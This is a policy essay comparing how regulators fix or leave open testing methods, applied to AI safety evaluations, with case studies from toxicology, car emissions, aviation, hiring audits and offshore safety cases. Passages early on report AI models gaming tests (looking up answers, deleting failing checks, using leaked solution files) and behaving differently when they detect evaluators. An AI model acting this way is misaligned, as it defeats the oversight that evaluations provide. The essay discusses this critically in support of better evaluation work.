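In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People under pressure to improve a number will look for the easiest way to do it, which may not improve what the number was meant to measure.

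A developer can easily raise a model's score on an ordinary benchmark by training it on the questions or on very similar ones. On a test of a dangerous ability, the developer usually wants a low score. If it knows the questions, it can train the model to refuse them or build a filter that blocks their wording, but somebody who phrases the request differently may still get help.

A safety team can game a test in this way without meaning to. If it checks its work against the same 100 questions every week, it will tend to keep changes that help on those questions, whether or not they help on others. Some carmakers cheated deliberately, programming their cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

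AI models can also game a test themselves. The Network lists cases where models search online for the answers, remove checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. It suggests cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and using other AI models to look for cheating in the logs. A regulator could require both, but models may find loopholes that nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote the rule.

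Models may also respond to who seems to be testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

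Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubted that random samples of real use would be enough, because they do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

Standard-setters can make some kinds of gaming harder by fixing a test but keeping its questions secret. NIST's AI centre and the company Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has run DualChem on roughly 30 leading models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions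 correctly, so the test is not yet saturated.

NIST also launched a wider programme of secret tests in July 2026, with common data, metrics and scoring. It will first test models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned people not to read too much into the early results because the programme has few datasets so far.

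Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. Secrecy can also be lost during testing. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to use them in training. Secrecy also does not help when a model can detect from a question's style that it is probably being tested.

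### What official guidance leaves open

Official bodies have so far mostly agreed with the critics about methods. NIST plans a testing standard that defines terms and sets out processes and fundamental requirements for any AI system. Specific methods would go in an appendix, if anywhere, because they vary so much and some are immature. NIST also notes that evaluators cannot assess some characteristics rigorously enough for high-assurance work, and that results hold only for a limited time.

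Agreement on terms would still be useful. For example, NIST uses "testing" to mean a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, and treats it as only one way of evaluating a system. Under that definition, asking a model fixed questions is a test, but an open-ended search for the best prompt is not.

The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to clarify whether its standard would cover conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or process meets stated requirements. The answer affects how specific the standard must be, because a certifier needs requirements clear enough that a product or process could fail them.

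AI 800-2 describes methods in more detail, but it is voluntary. Its comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by December. The Network's guidance in July still referred readers to the initial draft.

NIST has continued to publish drafts on other kinds of evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) contrasted this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so the final guidance is unlikely to appear before spring.

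The Network's guidance is more practical than NIST's outline but covers only existing tests that a computer can score. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, and evaluations of how a model tends to behave. It refers evaluators to other sources for problems specific to testing AI agents and does not cover how to interpret results. A regulator that adopted it as a minimum standard would still have no rules for many of the evaluations that matter most for safety.

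The Network also warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards things that a machine can easily score, even if those are poor substitutes for what they want to measure. A standard that required automatic scoring for consistency would make this worse.

### How people find broken tests

Supporters of fixed standards can reply that people found the errors in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was fixed and public. Many models had tried the same problems, so OpenAI could see which problems models often failed and check whether those problems were flawed. If every evaluator had written its own problems, nobody would have had so many failures to compare.

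FrontierMath suggests that a test does not have to be public for this to work. Epoch keeps most of the problems private but has still corrected errors in them. A government institute could run a secret test on many models and investigate the questions that nearly all of them got wrong.

This is a good argument for having some common tests, but common tests can mislead many people before anyone notices the errors. OpenAI published its audit about 18 months after the human review that gave SWE-bench Verified its name. The audit also concentrated on problems that models failed, which is a poor way to find checks that accept wrong answers. Because the benchmark was public, its problems could also end up in models' training data.

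### How often a standard would need revision

A regulator can revise standards or set them to expire unless renewed. How quickly it would need to act depends on how fast the approved tests get worse.

In another invented example, a new standard requires a test that initially catches 80% of dangerous models, but its catch rate falls by one percentage point a month as models change. Without the standard, evaluators would catch 70% on average, as in the earlier example where half used a weak test, and would keep that average by updating their methods. The required test would catch more dangerous models for the first ten months and fewer after that.

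Suppose each revision restores the test's catch rate to 80%, and the rate then falls by d percentage points a month. If the regulator revises the test every T months, the average catch rate is 80 − dT/2 per cent. This is above 70% only if T is less than 20/d. The regulator would therefore have to revise the test more often than every 20 months if the rate falls by one point a month, and more often than about every 6.7 months if it falls by three.

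Nobody knows the real rate for safety tests, and it probably varies a lot from test to test. A national agency might manage a revision every 20 months, but given the slow start to NIST's testing standard, a revision every seven months looks unrealistic for a document that needs international consensus. Regulators could move faster by putting the general requirement in the standard and letting an expert body maintain the list of approved tests.

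Revision also fixes errors more easily than saturation. Epoch corrected many errors in one update, but the new Tier 4 was saturated within about three months. To fix that, people have to write and check harder problems, and scores on the new test will not be directly comparable with scores on the old one. The Network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that readers can at least tell which one produced a result.

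### When evaluators are free to do less

Evaluators can use flexibility to test models less, though people who argue for it tend to assume they will use it to test models better. A developer in a hurry could try one prompt, get a low score and stop. Few readers would notice, because developers publish so little about their elicitation.

Preregistration can prevent some abuses without prescribing the same method for everyone. Evaluators write down their planned experiments and have them reviewed and approved before they start working with the model, which the Network describes as best practice. This makes it harder to pick a convenient scoring rule after seeing the results, but an evaluator could still preregister a plan to try one prompt once. Reviewers must be able to reject such a plan as too weak, and to do that they need some idea of the minimum standard.

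Even an outdated minimum could help. A 2026 rule that required ten attempts and a prompt tuned to the model might look weak by 2028, but it would still rule out an evaluation that consisted of one careless attempt. The rule would do much more harm if regulators accepted only results obtained by the 2026 method, because evaluators who had since found a better way to uncover a dangerous ability could not use their results as evidence.

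## Regulators that fixed the test in advance

Regulators in other fields have fixed tests in advance for decades, so there is some real experience to compare with the invented numbers. Toxicology laboratories, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and, since 2023, employers in New York City have had to meet such rules. The results depended a great deal on which part of the test the regulator fixed.

### Laboratory safety studies

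Before a company can sell a new drug or pesticide, it has to give regulators the results of safety studies, many of them on animals. In the 1970s companies often paid private laboratories to run the studies, and regulators relied heavily on the laboratories' reports.

Industrial Bio-Test in Chicago was the largest private laboratory in the US at the time. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or between 35% and 40% of all the tests in the country's private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. It also falsified data. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, had approved some pesticides based on this data, and many of them then needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former officials of the laboratory of mail fraud and making false statements to the government.

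Regulators had descriptions of these studies but could not tell by reading them that some of the descriptions were false. Asking for longer descriptions would not have helped much.

The FDA, which regulates drugs in the US, also inspected laboratories in the 1970s and found that some had not followed acceptable practice. It issued rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in December 1978, which took effect in June 1979. The EPA later wrote similar rules because of the Industrial Bio-Test case.

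Swidersky explains in *Quality Assurance and Good Lab Practice* that the rules cover staff, facilities, equipment, test substances, the protocol, the conduct of the study, quality assurance, and the archiving of data, records and specimens. Much of this is a minimum standard for record-keeping. If a laboratory reports that 50 rats ate a pesticide for two years and three developed tumours, an inspector can ask to see the feeding records and tissue samples, so a laboratory that made up the rats would also have to fabricate the tissue.

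The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes test guidelines that tell a laboratory how to run particular kinds of study, including which species and doses to use and which organs to examine. GLP does not specify the experiment. In 1981 OECD members agreed to accept one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory had followed both the test guidelines and the OECD's version of GLP. A company can therefore run a study once and use it in many countries, which saves a lot of money and spares many animals.

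Mutual acceptance works only if the rules match. When the FDA eased its GLP rules in 1987, it received eight comments urging it to get the EPA to do the same. Otherwise, laboratories working under both agencies would still have to meet the EPA's stricter rules and would gain nothing.

By 1984 FDA inspections had shown that a large majority of toxicology laboratories were following the rules. How much fraud the rules prevented is unknown, but they did not prevent all of it. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry-funded testing, points to a fraud at another contract laboratory, Craven Labs, in the 1990s, when both agencies' rules had been in force for years.

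### Bisphenol A and the limits of good records

A laboratory can follow GLP perfectly and still run an experiment that could not have detected the harm. This was the main complaint in a long dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical in some hard plastics and the linings of food cans.

In their safety reviews, the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave special prominence to two industry-funded studies that followed Good Laboratory Practices (GLP). They gave much less weight to many studies that did not follow GLP but that other scientists had independently replicated. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that public health decisions should instead rest on studies with appropriate protocols and controls and the most sensitive methods, whether or not they followed GLP.

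Suppose a chemical causes a defect in one rat in 50. If a laboratory gives it to 50 rats, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none of them will have the defect. Better records would not lower that chance, but using more rats or a strain more sensitive to the chemical would.

Researchers can check whether an experiment is sensitive enough by including a positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals don't show the effect, the experiment could not have detected it, so finding no effect from the tested chemical is very weak evidence that the chemical is harmless.

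The scientist who had directed some of the criticised rat and mouse studies replied that Myers and colleagues had overlooked the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official guidelines. This reply has some merit, because a regulator needs some protection against invented data. Myers and colleagues could answer that independent replication also protects against fraud and does not depend on GLP. But replication helps little with a new chemical that only its manufacturer has studied.

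In 2023 EFSA lowered its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, citing effects on the immune system. The earlier reassurance now looks badly misplaced, though the change does not show that the preference for GLP studies was the reason.

### European car emissions

For many years, European regulators tested the fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of every new type of car on the same laboratory cycle. The car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that took 20 minutes, according to Auto Express. With no traffic, hills or weather, every car faced the same conditions and another laboratory could repeat the test.

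The ICCT, an independent research organisation, compared the official figures with what drivers got on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) used data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The gap grew from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The ICCT reports that the average official figure fell by 30% over the same period.

| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2 emissions (g/km) | 170 | 119 | −30% |
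| How far road emissions exceeded the official figure | about 8% | 39% | |
| Implied road emissions (g/km) | about 184 | about 165 | about −10% |

The last row is approximate because it combines the two above it. Official emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre and road emissions by about 18, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* gives the same fraction.

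The exact size of the gap depends on which cars are in the data. The 2017 edition of the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road*, which covered about 1.1 million cars, put the gap at 42% in 2016. The later edition found almost no change between 2016 and 2017. Both editions show the gap more than quadrupling since 2001.

Carmakers could legally widen the gap because they knew the test speeds in advance, second by second, and could choose technology that did well at those speeds. For example, switching the engine off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test where the car spends a lot of time standing still than on a motorway. Goodhart's law describes this problem. The ICCT estimated that the gap added £350 a year to the average driver's fuel bill.

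The fixed cycle did not even make cars properly comparable, because the gap between official and on-road emissions was much larger for some models than for others. In 2015 the gap was about 50% for some cars from Mercedes, BMW and Peugeot. A buyer who trusted the official figures could therefore pick the dirtier car. For example, a car with an official figure of 119 grams per kilometre and a gap of 50% emits about 179 on the road, more than the 169 emitted by a car with an official figure of 130 and a gap of 30%.

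### Volkswagen and the tests on the road

From 2009, Volkswagen illegally installed software, known as a defeat device, in some 11 million diesel cars. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was probably being tested in a laboratory, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

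Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, noticed the problem in 2014 after driving diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have revealed it, because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass that test.

The EU has required on-road tests for nitrogen oxides since 2016, according to an ICCT fact sheet (2016). For CO2 and fuel consumption, regulators introduced a longer and more realistic laboratory cycle, which applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The ICCT's researchers expected the new cycle to roughly halve the gap between laboratory and on-road figures, but they also warned of new loopholes, as CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported. The European Commission later used fuel meters inside cars to put the gap at around 20% for petrol and diesel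 cars first registered in 2021, so the new cycle did help.

Europe kept its laboratory tests alongside the road tests. Road tests are worse for comparing cars because no two drives are the same, but it is much harder to design a car just to pass them.

The ICCT also wanted independent bodies to take cars at random from the production line and test them, as US rules already required. A carmaker that picks its own test car can prepare that car with unusual care. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* reports that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the US than in Europe. The two systems differ in other ways, so random checks may explain only part of the difference.

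### Small aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is legally required to set minimum standards for aircraft design. Its standards for small aircraft, called Part 23, cover those with up to 19 seats that weigh up to 19,000 pounds (about 8.6 tonnes).

The old Part 23 often told manufacturers how to design an aircraft. A rule might specify a particular kind of valve in the fuel system, for example. Such a rule works well for conventional aircraft, but it doesn't fit an electric aircraft with no fuel system, and it can prohibit a safer arrangement. In 2013 Congress told the FAA to rewrite the rules. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced the prescriptive design requirements with performance-based ones, which state what the aircraft must achieve. According to Airport Technology, the aims included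 lower costs and faster adoption of safety technology.

According to a later FAA notice, the agency based the new requirements on the level of safety in the old ones, except on icing and loss of control by the pilot.

Under a performance requirement, a manufacturer has to work out how to prove that its aircraft complies. The FAA solved this by accepting technical standards from ASTM, a private standards organisation. A manufacturer that follows an accepted standard knows that the FAA will recognise the result. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) describes these standards as "one means, but not the only means" of complying, so a manufacturer can also propose its own method.

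The FAA reviews the standards that industry writes before accepting them. In 2020 it reported that it had reviewed 35 ASTM standards as a basis for complying with 65 sections of Part 23. It accepted some parts unchanged and others only with its own changes or additions. According to the FAA, it was still doing this in 2025.

This arrangement lets the detailed methods change faster than the law. Congress and the FAA took about three years to replace the old rule, while the FAA published at least six lists of accepted standards between May 2018 and November 2026, about one every 20 months on average. Each list accepted the previous year's edition of the main ASTM standard. The latest is the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026). An AI regulator could probably update its tests at a similar pace, but that would still be too slow for tests that go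 out of date as quickly as FrontierMath.

The FAA also noted in 2022 that it meant the accepted methods on the lists for traditional aircraft, "not for novel designs". A manufacturer with a new kind of aircraft has to work out with the FAA how to show that the aircraft is safe.

It is hard to judge whether the new Part 23 has made flying safer. Small aircraft stay in service for decades, so most of those flying today predate the change, and any effect on accidents will take a long time to show.

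The aviation industry's worst recent failure was a failure of independent checking. Boeing's 737 MAX, a large airliner, falls under different rules, but Brundage and colleagues report that the FAA had let Boeing certify 96% of its parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the FAA's interests said they felt undue pressure from management. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Congress then limited how much of a safety-critical system a manufacturer could certify for itself. A regulator that allows several ways to comply needs staff who can judge whether each is good enough and who do not report to the company's managers.

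### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is the closest of these cases to AI evaluation because it covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped make the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

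The city also fixed the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, the ratio for women is about 0.98. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them.

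The city did not set a pass mark. One of its own worked examples, with 168 applicants whom an employer has scored for "culture fit", includes ratios that many people would find alarming:

| Group in the city's example | Applicants | Share scoring above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 | 75% | 1.00 |
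| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The groups in the example are so small that one more Asian woman scoring above the median would have raised her group's ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is an odd way to deal with small samples. The four Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to include their ratio, whereas in a data set of 100,000 people an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900.

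### Looking for the published audits

The law took effect in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

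The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways. Two firms could use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

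An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden it because it disliked the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

The published results were suspiciously good. US regulators and courts often use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet people in the auditing industry had told researchers that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

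Employers had a good reason to stay silent. The researchers calculated that the largest possible fine for ignoring the law was $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a poor result would give plaintiffs evidence. The city had chosen not to set a pass mark, but the 0.8 rule already worked as one, so the safest response to a failing result was not to publish it. The economists' argument that silence reveals the worst results did not hold here, because an employer could always say that it had nothing to disclose.

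In practice, employers used the 2% exclusion to leave out 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The fixed rule was meant to protect readers from unreliable numbers, but it also removed results for the groups they knew least about.

Later work found similar problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, could find only 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, and described how hard they were to locate. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing system, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as independent. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA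 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. The Cornell study goes further, recommending that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and that employers be required to send their audits to one public collection. It also suggests setting a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

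### What the fixed rules achieved

The clearest success is the mutual acceptance of safety data on chemicals, which needed two kinds of rule. Foreign regulators relied on test guidelines to know that a laboratory had chosen the right experiment, and on GLP to know that it had actually carried it out. Governments that want to accept one another's AI evaluations would need both kinds. Doing so would save them less money, because repeating an AI test costs much less than repeating a two-year animal study, but evaluators could spend more of their limited time with a model before its release on new tests.

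Fixed methods did little to catch fraud. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test, and Industrial Bio-Test could have claimed to follow any guideline. People uncovered the problems by examining Industrial Bio-Test's records and testing Volkswagen's cars on the open road. This is a strong argument for requiring AI evaluators to keep complete logs and let someone else inspect them, whether or not a regulator also fixes the method.

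Fixed tests have not reliably produced comparable results. Figures from the European driving cycle looked comparable but could rank two cars in the wrong order. New York's formula is the same for every employer, but employers decide whether to run it and publish the result, so the published ratios are probably the best ones.

All of these regulators kept some fixed requirements when they responded to failure. Europe added a second kind of test, and the FAA kept its safety requirements but let manufacturers choose how to meet them.

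### Where the likeness to AI evaluation breaks down

People often compare AI models that recognise when they are being tested to the Volkswagen case. But engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could look for the people responsible. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no single piece of code to find.

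On-road testing, the remedy for cars, does not carry over well to AI either. Researchers could compare official fuel figures with fuel use on real roads because millions of people drive and driving is mostly harmless. Evaluators can do roughly the same for a model's everyday misbehaviour by sampling ordinary use to see how often it lies or takes actions nobody asked for. They cannot measure the worst dangers this way, such as how much a model helps people build biological weapons, because they would have to wait for enough people to try.

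Part 23 depends on a long history of aircraft and accidents. The FAA could state what a small aircraft must achieve because it already had a working set of requirements. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that food safety has more than a century of research behind it, while the science of AI safety is still developing quickly. The FAA also wrote its accepted methods for traditional aircraft and excludes "novel designs" from them, and frontier AI models are closer to the novel designs. An AI regulator could copy Part 23's structure, but its list of accepted methods would be short at first.

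The main problem in New York was that nobody knew which employers the law covered. This should be much less of a problem with frontier AI, which has only a few, well-known developers. If one of them published no evaluation of a new model, journalists would notice the same day. New York's required calculation is also far simpler than a test for dangerous capabilities, because the auditor only has to count what happened to real applicants and doesn't have to get the best possible performance out of a model. But AI developers have the same reason to hide bad results, since a published finding that a model is dangerous could become evidence in a lawsuit.

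Toxicology is probably the best comparison, even though a chemical cannot recognise a test and stays the same after the study ends. In both fields, a careless test gives the result the company paying for it wants. Toxicology regulators, who had good reason to fear fraud, came to favour the studies with the best paperwork, and critics had to remind them to ask whether those studies could have detected an effect.

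AI evaluators can use a positive control too. They could train a model to have a certain ability and hide it, then see whether a testing team that hasn't been told finds it. If the team misses it, they learn that their methods can overlook a hidden ability, which record-keeping alone would not have revealed. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because an ability deliberately trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one that arose by itself.

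## Regulators that let firms describe and justify their own methods

Some regulators set a goal, let each company choose how to meet it, and ask the company to explain why its method works. British offshore oil regulators have done this since the 1990s and bank supervisors since the 2000s. In 2017 the US road safety regulator invited developers of self-driving cars to explain their methods, but the explanations did not need approval.

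### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen blamed communication failures and weak management, according to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990). Occidental's permit-to-work system, meant to keep workers informed of ongoing maintenance, had already failed in a fatal accident for which the company was prosecuted.

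Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) quoted Cullen as calling these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". An opposition MP, Frank Dobson, asked the minister to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had been responsible for 217 installations. The minister did not answer directly, but said that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that recruitment was difficult.

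Cullen recommended that the government replace most of its detailed offshore rules with goals. Each operator would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its installation was safe enough to operate. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that the operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk to workers from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". This meant that it could reject a safety measure only by proving that the cost and trouble would have been out of proportion to the risk.

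HSE then had to accept the safety case, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted one. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division, contrasted this in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* with the rules for chemical plants on land, whose operators only had to give the regulator certain information. He thought it would make no sense to demand proof of safety and then not decide whether the proof was good enough. The onshore reports were close to a described procedure because, unlike the offshore safety case, they did not have to persuade the regulator.

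The offshore system also kept some minimum standards. Operators could choose how to protect the refuge where workers would shelter from a fire, because a small unmanned installation needs different protection from a platform like Piper Alpha. Barrell rejected the view of some in the industry that everything should therefore be negotiable. By March 1996 the government had made four new sets of offshore regulations (Hansard, 1996), and some managers feared a return to detailed rules.

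Reading safety cases took a lot of people. The offshore division started with about 100 staff in April 1991, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95.

### Whether offshore safety cases worked

HSE's reviewers examined the documents critically. By the end of March 1995 they had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of issues, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and the rest management. By that date operators had resolved most of the serious issues, in some cases by installing new equipment or improving the fire protection of escape routes.

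The evidence that this saved lives is weaker. HSE looked at 13 installations whose safety cases had enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, so improvements at the other ten lowered expected deaths by only about 0.5 a year in total.

These were estimates from the operators' own risk models, and they assumed the operators would carry out the planned work. HSE also chose the installations because their data were good, and acknowledged that some improvements would have happened anyway after Piper Alpha. Actual death counts would not have settled the question so soon, because a few years without a disaster are likely even under a poor system.

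HSE paid researchers at Aberdeen University to survey the industry independently. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. The researchers estimated that companies would spend about £1.2 to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. Managers generally supported safety cases but complained about the paperwork. One manager had to write separate cases for several installations, even though some had the same design.

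The researchers also got 1,102 questionnaires back from offshore workers. Seventy-two per cent felt that requiring every installation to have an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. Almost a quarter of respondents thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, which suggests that many had never seen one.

HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* describes later regulations that still require operators to submit a safety case for acceptance. There is good evidence that reviewers made operators change their platforms, but the size of the effect on deaths is uncertain.

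### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel overflowed and touched a very hot pipe.

The aircraft had a safety case, which military regulations had required since 2002. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. His conclusion appears in the executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

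Three organisations had a chance to find it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not reveal how many hazards it had left unresolved.

The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

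Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" to the detriment of real safety. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. He found that military safety cases in general often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was sound.

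After a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, Cullen led another inquiry and heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Companies had relied on outside consultants to write them, mainly to satisfy the regulations. One former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to follow the paperwork when they should have been checking what was happening in practice.

Safety cases can also be biased by the question they set out to answer, because authors who have to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two engineers at the University of York, that authors should instead argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. He therefore proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases".

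The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name (MAA, 2014). In April 2010, it set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in response to the review. The MAA's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer's staff should write much of the safety case for its models, since they know most about them. But they also have an interest in releasing the models, so somebody else has to look for flaws in the argument.

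### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses if borrowers do not repay. Under international rules agreed in 1988, a bank multiplied each loan by a fixed risk weight and held capital worth at least 8% of the total. A loan to an ordinary company had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required at least €8 million of capital. The weight was the same for a very reliable company as for one close to bankruptcy.

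The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of national supervisors that writes these rules, published a replacement called Basel II in 2004. It let banks use their own estimates of risk if their supervisor approved. The most important of these estimates was the probability that a borrower would default within a year.

The Committee still fixed the formula that turned banks' estimates into capital requirements, and it required banks to have at least five years of data on defaults. Banks also had to use the same ratings in their own lending decisions, which made it harder to keep a separate model that made them look safer to the supervisor.

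Small differences between estimates had a large effect on how much capital banks needed. Suppose two banks each lend €100 million to the same company for two and a half years, and both expect to lose 45% of the money if it defaults. The first puts the chance of default at 0.10% a year and the second at 0.25%. Under the formula for large companies, the risk weights are 29.65% and 49.47%, so the first bank needs about €2.4 million of capital and the second about €4 million.

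A supervisor would struggle to tell which bank is right. A bank with 200 borrowers like this one should expect one default in five years if the lower estimate is correct and 2.5 if the higher one is. A bank that had seen a single default could defend either estimate. Supervisors could check that the bank had followed a sensible method, but they could not use the data to confirm its estimate.

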